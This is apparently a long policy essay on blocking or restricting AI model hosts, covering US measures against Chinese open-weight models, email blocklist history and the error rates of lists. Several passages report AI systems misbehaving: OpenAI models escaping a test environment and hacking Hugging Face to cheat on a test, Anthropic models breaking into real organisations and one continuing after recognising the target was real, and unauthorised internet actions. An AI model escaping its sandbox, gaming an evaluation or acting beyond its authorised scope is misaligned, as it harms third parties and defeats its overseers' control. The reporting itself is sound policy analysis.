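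Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could change how Hugging Face responds to pressure. Civitai gave way because it needed card payments from individuals, and Hugging Face has never seemed as dependent on them. Nvidia needs the American government's permission to export its best chips, so it would have much more to lose than an independent Hugging Face if officials wanted a model removed.

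## Can government lists keep a model off commercial hosts?

A government can order every company in its territory to refuse a model, which no private blocklist operator can do. As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have issued such an order against any Chinese open-weight model, although officials have considered several ways of restricting these models since 2025.

The three most used models on the routing service OpenRouter in October 2026 were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. American companies choose these models because they are cheap and work well, so a ban on hosting them would disrupt many ordinary businesses.

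### What each measure would forbid

Most of the measures under discussion would leave American hosts free to serve Chinese models to at least some customers.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Could an American host still serve the model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone sending controlled American goods, software or technology to the listed company | Yes | Includes Zhipu since January 2025 |
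| Treasury sanctions | Americans and companies in the United States | Not if it needs a contract with the developer | A threat since July |
| Supply-chain rule | American companies | No, if the rule covers hosting | Considered in 2025, then dropped |
| Host-liability order | American hosts | Yes, at its own risk | Considered in 2025, then dropped |
| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Yes, but not to those customers | In two bills |
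| Security advisory | Nobody | Yes | One published in September, about copying |
| Disclosure rule | American companies that use the model | Yes | Under discussion in November |

The Entity List, maintained by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, names foreign parties to which exporters may not send certain American goods, software or technology without a licence. A committee from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, as BIS explains in the January 2025 rule that added Zhipu. The licence requirement also covers shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a country, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025). The requirement doesn't cover what a listed company gives to Americans, so an American host can download the company's published weights and sell access to the model.

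News coverage has often been unclear on this point. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that listing Chinese AI companies would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", while Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the idea of export controls on imports "puzzling". A listing could still deter hosts. A host might need a licence to send the developer controlled technical data while fixing a fault, and a cautious legal department might prefer to avoid a listed company altogether.

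Treasury sanctions would go further, because they forbid Americans to do business with the target, as with the bulletproof hosts sanctioned in 2025. Their effect on a host would depend partly on the model's licence. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, large American providers could no longer sign one. Smaller providers wouldn't need an agreement, but whether they could keep using weights they had already downloaded would probably depend on the sanctions' wording.

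The Commerce Department can also restrict foreign technology that it considers a risk to American supply chains. It used this power in June 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, because Russian law compels companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category of products, covering technology for internet-connected cars from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests that the department could use either kind of ban to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or passing requests to services in China.

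Procurement bans work through the government's own purchases. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals, neither of which was law in mid-October 2026. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. A section of the Senate's defence bill would apply to the Defense Department and names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. It also covers "derivative models", which are made by retraining, compressing or merging a banned model or by training on its outputs.

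A company that sells to both the government and private customers might drop a banned model everywhere to avoid running two versions of its software. A host with no government customers could ignore the ban.

### Zhipu

Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.AI, wrote a risk framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI. In January 2025, BIS added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to the Entity List for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu said the listing would have little effect on its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*.

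Eighteen months later, the American company Hugging Face used one of Zhipu's models to investigate a break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the company to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) explains that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered because the analysis involved real attack commands and the models' developers couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

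The listing was no obstacle for Hugging Face because it didn't need to send Zhipu anything. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have also built Zhipu's models into their products. Either company would need a licence to ship Zhipu a server full of advanced American chips.

The listing was meant to hold back Zhipu's own work and may have done so, but Zhipu kept producing powerful models. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 a US government institute judged Zhipu's newest model more capable at cyberattacks than any other open-weight model released so far. Nobody knows how good that model would have been if Zhipu could have bought American chips freely.

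Two newer restrictions may be having more effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blames them for delaying Zhipu's next big model, GLM-5.5. One is the November rule on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, which applies to large Chinese customers whether or not they are on the Entity List. The other is the barriers that OpenAI and Anthropic put up to stop competitors copying their models. Neither affects the Zhipu models that American hosts already have.

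### The measures that officials dropped in 2025

According to Axios, the Trump administration considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025. It could have put more developers on the Entity List, issued an advisory discouraging American companies from using their models, or written supply-chain rules against the models. The fourth was an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four.

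The order might have worked like a ban for large hosts, even though it would not have named any forbidden model. No one can test a model thoroughly enough to rule out every hidden flaw. Microsoft hosts Chinese open-weight models and warns in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", leaving safety checks to the customer. The order would have shifted that risk back to Microsoft.

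Suppose a large cloud company earns $1 million a year in profit from a Chinese model. If it estimates a 1% annual chance of a breach that costs $300 million, its expected loss is $3 million a year, and it should drop the model. A small inference provider might earn $100,000 from the same model and own only $2 million in assets. It can't pay out more than it has, so a 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $20,000 a year, and it can keep serving the model. Without an insurance requirement, the order could have moved Chinese models from hosts with large security teams to hosts with almost none.

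Heron, the hypothetical inference provider, operates outside the United States, so the order wouldn't have bound it. American customers who lost access to a Chinese model at home might have gone to Heron instead.

### Kimi K3 and the argument over copying

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The model scored near the top of several rankings and cost much less than comparable American models. Its performance and price revived interest in the measures that officials had dropped. Some officials who had opposed those measures had also left.

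The administration's main public complaint concerned how Moonshot had made the model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of large-scale distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that officials accepted small-scale or authorised distillation as normal practice but called it theft when companies did it covertly and in bulk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table".

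Moonshot denied the accusation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Anthropic's Fable 5, the model Moonshot had supposedly copied, probably came out too late to make a difference. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. The accusation could still be true, because Moonshot might have collected a lot of Fable 5's answers without gaining much from them.

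In August, the White House settled on a voluntary testing framework that it didn't plan to publish. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, developers can submit closed models for review before release, and the framework doesn't restrict open models after release.

In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models. According to the advisory, the companies hid behind proxy services and bought subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

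The advisory's three main recommendations are that American AI developers watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share information with cloud companies and routing services. None of these involves a host dropping a Chinese model. The third could lead to something like a shared blocklist, but it would list customers rather than models.

Anthropic announced its own defences in October. Zhou reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and claimed a 90–99% cut in the reasoning that copiers could extract. It urged other companies to adopt similar defences, because copiers would otherwise move to less protected services. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government action.

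In July, Uren thought the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List. By mid-October, according to Zhou, it had not listed any over distillation.

### The disclosure plan

On 18 November Reuters reported that officials were considering making American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The story, published in the Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, describes the plan as a way to "name and shame" companies without angering industry or Beijing with new restrictions. It was unclear how much support the plan had.

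Airbnb, one of the companies it would cover, replied that it used mostly American models and ran its few Chinese ones only through approved providers in the United States. The Chinese embassy objected to politicising trade and technology.

Such a rule might work on consumer companies, as publishing spam figures did on banks and hospitals. Airbnb's guests may care whether a Chinese model reads their messages, even if they don't know where it runs. A software company whose customers are mostly programmers may lose nothing by disclosing that it uses a Chinese model. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that a label would mean little without public test results, because customers couldn't tell a risky model from a safe one.

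### The House report

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into how American companies use Chinese models. The inquiry also looked at where the models came from and whether American alternatives were good enough, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

The committees questioned three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises their answers:

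- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one was part of a larger system and would take an estimated six months.
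- Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Cutting off payments, which badly hurt sellers of counterfeit software, would therefore not have directly affected the two companies' use of the models.

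The report finds that Chinese models are widely used but that their use is poorly tracked, that the United States lacks an equally good and cheap alternative, and that much of China's progress depends on copying American models. It describes open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and warns that ordinary tests may miss some of the models' flaws. The evidence about business use is detailed, but it comes from only three technology companies and doesn't show how common such use is elsewhere.

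The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from the telecoms company Huawei. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Chinese models can be harder to find than radio masts, since Composer 2 shows that a company can build one into a product without its customers knowing. The comparison is weaker on removal, because DoorDash expects to replace most of its Chinese models almost at once.

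The twelve recommendations include support for American open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. None of these measures would stop a commercial host from serving Chinese models to its other customers.

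The report also warns about hackers who breached several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in September and October. The hackers reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban would have hindered them only if they relied on an American host.

Later news has mostly been about chips and copying. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, from 25 November, describes how the new chip rule and the American companies' defences are putting pressure on Chinese developers. At the start of December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress the company had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of Nvidia's restricted chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. No new restriction on hosting Chinese models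 seems to have followed by early December.

### How Europe blocked Russian state media

If the United States ordered hosts to refuse certain models, some would probably comply late or incompletely. Compliance was uneven, for example, after the European Union banned the distribution of the Russian news outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022. The EU added more outlets later, and internet providers had to work out for themselves how to block the websites.

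Kristoff, Resing and colleagues (2024) measured the result in *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media*, using several networks of test machines, including small devices that volunteers run on their own internet connections. From August 2022 to September 2023, these devices looked up the sanctioned sites' domain names through their internet providers' DNS servers. The researchers counted an error or a false address as a block.

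About 45% of the devices were blocked from at least one outlet in the first round of sanctions, compared with 19% for the second round and 17% for the fourth. Devices in Slovenia were often blocked from the first outlets but from none of those added later. These figures may understate compliance if they include devices in European countries outside the EU.

Of the providers that blocked RT's main site, 77% did so within three months. Some Austrian providers took months to block domains that German providers were already blocking, and some German providers were slow to restore two sites after the regulator removed them from its list.

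Providers were inconsistent in blocking copies of the banned sites. RT's Spanish site appeared under new domain names, which Austrian providers blocked but Spanish ones did not. The German regulator listed test.rtde.live but not rtde.live, so German providers blocked only the first. Austrian providers blocked only the second.

Most providers blocked sites through the DNS, which users could get around by switching to a public DNS service such as Google's. The most complete blocks came from machines at or near the website's own server. A company that protected two of the Sputnik sites from attacks seems to have refused visitors from much of the EU. Few companies used this method, perhaps because it can also block unrelated sites that share an address.

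An American ban on hosting would have some advantages over the European one, because it would apply directly to the companies that serve the model, and officials could contact the main clouds and hubs individually. But hosts would face the same problem with copies. Someone could retrain Kimi K3 slightly, compress it and upload it under a new name. A list of exact names or files would not cover that copy. Under the Senate's broader definition of a derivative, each host would have to decide how much of a model came from somewhere else, and hosts that feared penalties might delete anything that looked related.

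### Should hosts refuse Chinese models?

Security officials have evidence that Chinese models behave differently from American ones. A DeepSeek model complied every time the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked it for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models nearly always refused. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Running such a model on American servers keeps customers' data out of China but doesn't remove the flaws from the code it writes.

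Even so, *Test, Standardize, Restrict* opposes an immediate ban, because nobody can recall downloaded weights and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. It proposes regular public tests costing about $60 million a year, then voluntary standards for cloud providers, and only then restrictions on hosts. This approach would also give hosts a reason they could explain to customers for refusing a model.

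Companies that build on open models want to keep their choice of models. A letter opposing restrictions had 179 signatories at first, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Lawfare counts more than 230 companies and organisations in addition to Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Uren gives three good reasons for using Chinese models: they are cheaper, companies can run them on their own hardware, and Hugging Face has found them useful for cybersecurity. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that export controls on models fail to achieve their aims, and that the companies providing access are often best placed to act.

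Many of the participants stand to gain or lose money. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it benefits when open models spread. Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". That accusation is less convincing against OpenAI now that it has joined the letter. Anthropic, which didn't sign, opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but wants measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

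*Regulate, Don't Ban* also proposes testing every capable model, whatever its origin, for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Models that failed could not enter the American market. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the US could enforce such a ban at home because model hubs and big American clouds have to obey it. Some people would still get the models, but MacCarthy thinks driving the models underground would deter most companies and users.

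The main objection is that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards after it passes testing. MacCarthy replies that people can also retrain closed models to misbehave. This isn't very persuasive, because a closed model's developer can usually shut down the retrained version. Testing open-weight models with their safeguards removed would make more sense, since criminals will use them that way. The government would then have to decide how much dangerous ability to allow, and a strict limit could exclude the best American open-weight models too.

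### Lists by country and lists by danger

A list based on national origin and one based on safety tests would often disagree about the same model.

| Model on an American host | List of Chinese models | List of models that fail a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| A small Qwen model that answers hotel guests | Included | Probably not included |
| A Mistral model with its refusals removed | Not included | Included if it is capable enough |
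| Zhipu's newest model | Included | Probably included |
| Composer 2 | Included only if the list covers derivatives | Depends on its own results |

An origin list is easier to draw up because officials only have to establish who made a model, but it leaves out dangerous models from France or the United States and includes harmless ones from China. A list of companies accused of distillation would have a similar problem, because a copied model may be no more dangerous than one trained from scratch.

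A safety list could cover altered models of any nationality, but it would leave out some of the committees' concerns. Airbnb could become dependent on a Chinese model even if it passed every test. The model might also repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, which is a political problem for some customers but not a safety risk like helping someone attack a power station.

Neither kind of list depends on how carefully a host operates. A provider that checked its customers and watched for misuse would still have to drop a listed model, while Heron could keep serving an unlisted one to anyone with a card number.

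### What China and other countries do

China already requires foreign and domestic developers to get approval before offering a model to the public there. The Cyberspace Administration of China checks whether the model meets its content rules. This system is closer to an allowlist than a blocklist, and its purpose is partly political. Supporters of testing in the United States cite it as a reason China could hardly object.

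Beijing might also reduce the supply of new models. In July, Uren reported signs that China was considering export restrictions on open-weight models, and the November House report mentions possible limits on foreign access to the most advanced ones. If China stopped publishing its best models, American hosts could keep running the ones they had but would lose access to future versions, even without an American ban.

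Other governments may want those models to remain available. Just Security argues that most countries can't afford to build a leading model and that many don't want to rely entirely on expensive closed ones. An American list would not bind a host in such a country unless the host depended on American suppliers or its government adopted the list. MacCarthy regards these foreign hosts as the real gap in enforcement and proposes cooperation with China on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

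American controls on closed models could make open ones more attractive abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A foreign company that lost access that day would have had good reason to download Kimi K3 when it came out the following month.

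## How often would a list hit the wrong party?

Suppose a list is meant to cover inference providers that serve models with their safeguards removed. If the publisher misreads a model's name and lists a provider that has only ordinary models, that is a false positive. Heron, the hypothetical provider with two altered models among its forty, belongs on the list, but customers who use only the other 38 models would also lose their supplier. More careful checking reduces false positives but doesn't prevent this collateral damage, because Heron is listed correctly.

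### Errors in network blocklists

Nobody has measured the error rate of a general list of AI hosts, because no such list exists. The closest evidence comes from lists of internet addresses that attack or spam others. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, compared 47 of these lists, both free and paid, from December 2017 to July 2018.

The lists had little in common. Among lists of addresses that scan the internet for weaknesses, 73% of entries appeared on only one list. The figure was 88% for addresses that try to guess passwords, and over 97% for each of the other four kinds of list. So whether a party gets blocked depends heavily on which list an enforcer picks. An entry that appears on only one list isn't necessarily wrong, because each publisher sees a different part of the internet.

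Mail blocklists differed just as widely. SDSC's *Blacklists Compared* (2003) looked up 7,300 connecting addresses on every known public list. The longest list included 3,491 of them, Spamhaus's main list had 716 and ORDB's relay list had 138. SDSC considered the longest list too aggressive to be widely useful.

Paying for a list doesn't solve the problem. *A different cup of TI?* reports that paid lists also overlapped very little, and that the few entries two vendors shared appeared on one list about a month after the other, on average. Of fourteen security professionals who told the researchers how they chose paid lists, most relied on informal judgement and cared more about saving their analysts' time than about catching every threat. Customers like these may not notice many of a list's mistakes.

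Li and colleagues used a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused addresses, to see how much the lists missed. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a machine that tries many of them is probably scanning. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million apparent scanners. The nine scanning lists together included only 1.7% of them, and about 10% of those that had probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

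Wrong entries were harder to measure because no complete record exists of who attacked whom. Li and colleagues looked for entries that were obviously mistaken or would cause obvious disruption. Thirty-three of the 47 lists contained at least one address that was unreachable on the internet at the time, although some publishers may include these deliberately. Twenty-one lists contained addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. About 1.6% of the new entries in one paid list of malware servers belonged to content-delivery services, where one address can serve many unrelated sites.

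These checks give only a minimum. A home computer that somebody listed by mistake would pass all of them.

Li and colleagues also examined eight lists of hashes of malicious files, similar to Wagner and Cetinic's list of models deleted from Civitai. Less than 1% of the entries on each list matched known legitimate software, though the matches included the Windows calculator. Blocking a hash also doesn't affect anyone else's files.

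By contrast, several people may share an internet address at once, or a provider may reassign it to someone else the next day. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, followed 151 public blocklists for 83 days. They found shared addresses by contacting users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent and noting when two or more replied from the same address at once. They found addresses that providers often reassign by using the connection records of small measuring devices in people's homes.

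Of 2.2 million listed addresses, at least 29,700 were shared and 22,700 were in ranges that providers reassigned daily, a little over 1% each. The true numbers must be higher because the method missed anyone who didn't use BitTorrent and any area without a measuring device. About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address.

Ramanathan and colleagues detected only two users behind 68.5% of the shared addresses, though the most heavily shared address had 78. The average shared address left the list within ten days, but some stayed listed for as long as 44 days. They also surveyed 65 network operators, 59% of whom used blocklists to block traffic without weighing other evidence.

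A list of the addresses that agents use could hit the wrong party, because many customers of a cloud browser service may share one address. A list of AI hosts by company name would avoid this problem.

### Listing a whole network

Some blocklist publishers cause collateral damage on purpose. In *The Spam Problem*, Jacob (2002) describes running a mail server that had never sent spam but was blocked because a list covered its provider's whole address range. The publisher hoped that innocent customers would complain to the provider or leave. Jacob objected that leaving meant reconfiguring computers and giving everyone a new email address.

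UCEPROTECT Level 3 automatically lists a whole network when more than 100 of its addresses, and at least 0.2% of the total, have been flagged within a week, according to Intra2net's *Results for dnsbl-3.uceprotect.net*. The percentage adjusts for the network's size, as reputation scores do. In a network of a million addresses, 2,000 flagged addresses would be enough to list the other 998,000.

None of those 998,000 would be a false positive, because the publisher states the rule openly. According to HetrixTools (2021), the publisher's website says the list is for "hardliners" and will probably harm innocent users. The site recommends adding two points to a message's spam score for a match, with five points marking it as spam.

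Not everyone follows that advice. In *Is anyone else out there aware that the UCEProtect Level 3 email* (2009), D'Arcy Cain complained that some sites had cut off his network because of another customer of the same large provider. Another operator blamed the sites that had blocked mail solely because of the list.

In 2016 Saeed Osali's network was on a blocklist, with about 0.2% of its addresses flagged. Osali asked other operators whether to pay roughly 500 euros for removal or wait until the network had gone a week without new offences. Tim (2016) replied that Osali must already have been getting a lot of complaints.

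This kind of pressure can get a host to change its practices. After UCEPROTECT listed its network, the hosting company Contabo made changes to meet the list's rules, according to Contabo's *Why is My IP Address Blacklisted by UCEPROTECT?*. Contabo also told customers that big mail providers such as Gmail didn't use the list, so it seems to have acted even though most of its customers' mail was probably still getting through.

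The equivalent for AI would be to list Heron's cloud provider until it dropped Heron. If the provider had 5,000 customers, 4,999 of them would suffer for something they didn't do.

### Lists that blocked everyone

Lewis and Sergeant report that several DNSBL operators shut down their lists by marking every address on the internet as listed, sometimes without warning. They usually did this to get administrators to stop sending queries. Tens of thousands of sites may use a popular list, and many don't monitor it, so this kind of shutdown would suddenly make their servers refuse all mail.

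The same thing can happen by accident. If an operator lets the list's domain name expire, its next owner may answer every lookup with the address of an advertising page. Some mail software treats any answer as a listing, so it would reject every message.

Mail servers can protect themselves by regularly looking up 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. A working DNSBL never lists that address, so a server can stop using any list that does. Lewis and Sergeant also ask operators to give at least a month's warning before closing a list and to keep its domain name indefinitely.

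An allowlist fails in the opposite way. If the registrar of a system like AIRP disappeared, customers' copies of the register would expire and honest providers would start failing the check. Anyone who relies on either kind of list needs to decide beforehand what to do when it stops working.

### Which safeguards would work for AI hosts?

RFC 6471, by Lewis and Sergeant, is non-binding advice from a research group. Several of its recommendations would suit a list of AI hosts with little change.

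| Safeguard | Would it work for AI hosts? |
|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and follow them | Yes, if a host can tell in advance whether it meets them |
| Keep evidence for every listing | Yes, though the publisher may have to keep dangerous answers private |
| Disclose how broad the listings are | Yes |
| Let listings expire | Only if the publisher can afford to test hosts again |
| Remove entries on request, without questions | Poorly |
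| Answer removal requests within two days, or seven at most | Yes, though a new test may take longer |
| Never charge for removal | Yes |
| Test a machine only when there is a reason to suspect it | Yes, but few victims know which host to report |

Automated mail lists can safely remove entries on request because they quickly detect when a machine starts sending spam again. They would have no similar way to detect an AI host restoring its altered models after leaving a list. The list's publisher would have to keep checking, preferably at unpredictable times.

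Without quick detection, the publisher also has to decide whom to believe. Levine (2025) told network operators that everyone on a blocklist insists the listing is a mistake. Some are confused and many lie, but occasionally one is right, and Levine warned that the valid complaints are hard to tell from the rest.

Lewis and Sergeant accept that publishers may charge the people who use a list. But they argue that charging the listed party for removal comes too close to extortion, and they recommend avoiding any list that does so. Publishers of AI lists might be tempted to charge for removal because retesting a host costs money. Publishers should also keep good records because companies have sued over listings they considered wrongful.

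When a fault creates false entries, Lewis and Sergeant advise removing every entry that might be affected, even those only slightly in doubt. This advice would matter for a list that relied on an AI model to classify hosts, since one error in the model's classification could produce hundreds of wrong entries.

### Why an accurate test can produce a bad list

Suppose there are 10,000 AI hosts and 1% of them, or 100, are dangerous. A test catches 95% of the dangerous hosts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. A blocklist based on this test would contain 95 dangerous hosts and 198 harmless ones, so about two in three listings would be wrong.

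The test produces so many errors because there are 99 harmless hosts for every dangerous one. If *p* is the share of hosts that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous hosts that the test catches and *f* the share of harmless hosts that it wrongly flags, then

share of listings that are correct = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The same test gives very different results as *p* changes:

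| Dangerous hosts among 10,000 | Correct listings | Wrong listings | Share of listings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,180 | 4,921 | 96 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| 40 | 38 | 199 | 84% |

The top and bottom rows use the shares of open relays that Hoffman found in January 1998 and August 2002. With a test this inaccurate, a relay list would have worked well in 1998 and badly in 2002. Real relay lists could rely on a trial message, a much more accurate test.

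If 1% of hosts are dangerous, then to keep wrong listings to 5% of the list, the publisher would need a test that wrongly flagged only about one harmless host in 2,000.

Alternatively, the publisher could test only hosts that somebody had complained about. Suppose 500 hosts drew complaints, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones. The test would correctly list 76 and wrongly list about eight, so about 90% of the listings would be right. But the list would miss 24 dangerous hosts, 20 of them because nobody had complained about them.

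A second test could also help. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 dangerous hosts and only four of the 198 harmless ones. But two tests may well make the same mistakes. For example, if both count any help with hacking as a failure, both will flag a provider whose customers are security researchers.

### The same model for attackers and defenders

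Hugging Face needed that kind of help in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. Over a weekend, the models collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of internal machines. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

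The staff first tried commercial models, which were Anthropic's according to Fortune (2026), but the models' safeguards interfered with the work. They then used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the timeline, trace the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. Because they ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

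Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model of their own checked and ready before an attack. It also says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

Developers can reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams access to its models for defensive work. But a company that applies only after a break-in could lose time waiting for approval.

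A test that sent attack commands to AI hosts and counted every useful answer as a failure would probably flag any provider of GLM-5.2. Hugging Face had its own hardware, but a small company might have to rent the model from a provider like Heron. If other companies refused to deal with Heron, the small company could lose access to the model during an attack.

Whether that counts as an error depends on the wording of the criterion. If the list covers hosts whose models answer attack commands, Heron belongs on it and the small company is collateral damage. If it covers hosts that knowingly serve criminals, Heron is probably a false positive. A publisher could therefore report fewer false positives by broadening its criteria, without reducing the harm to anyone.

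### Companies too large to block

Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) identified the models responsible as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, both with their usual refusals reduced for the test. The models reached the internet through an unknown flaw in a software-installation service. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

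The models also used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on other services, and relayed traffic through one of these accounts. A DNSBL that listed attacking addresses might therefore have listed the service hosting that account, and harmed its other customers, without identifying OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A testing partner's environment had internet access by mistake, although the models were told it had none. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database of real data and continued its attack after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model broke into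 a third company but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during another test, run by the institute, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

A publisher who treated large and small companies alike would reach different results depending on the criterion:

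| Criterion | OpenAI and Anthropic | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Its models broke into outside systems | Listed | Not listed, because nobody has traced a break-in to it |
| It runs models without their usual safeguards | Listed | Listed |
| It offers such models to the public | Not listed because of these tests | Listed |
| It ignores complaints | Not listed because of these incidents | Not listed |

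Listing every company whose models had broken into a system would punish those that looked for incidents and reported them. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything, so perhaps nobody would ever have known. If disclosure led to a listing, the next developer would have a reason not to look. A publisher could soften this by crediting a quick response. Anthropic, for example, stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs and notified the victims four days later.

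A list of everyone who runs models without safeguards would wrongly include the UK AI Security Institute and any developer that tests how dangerous its models can be.

Even if a publisher listed OpenAI, enforcers might not act on the listing. Suppose a routing service earns $10 million a year, including $3 million from requests to OpenAI's models and $10,000 from requests to Heron's. If a list named both companies, the service would probably drop Heron and ignore the OpenAI listing, or choose a list that left OpenAI out.

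Email blocklists had the same problem. Jacob argued that a list would lose its value if it blocked AOL, because users would complain that they could no longer get email from people there. Large providers were therefore "almost always going to be immune", while small and medium-sized ones suffered.

Size didn't protect Symantec's certificate business, though, or the large American mail provider that never closed spammers' accounts. In both cases, the enforcers could block the company's service partially or gradually, without cutting off all its customers at once.

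Other companies could also have used a narrow block in July 2026, refusing traffic they could identify as coming from OpenAI's test machines until OpenAI had secured them. OpenAI's ordinary customers would not have been affected. Hugging Face chose to investigate the attack with OpenAI. If a publisher listed a large developer that narrowly, it could do the same for Heron by listing the two altered models and not the other 38.

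## What have courts said about blocklists?

A host that appears on a blocklist can sue the publisher even if the listing is correct. Two well-known mail blocklists closed after legal trouble, and the publisher of a third spent five years fighting a multimillion-dollar judgment that courts eventually reduced to three dollars.

### The mail cases

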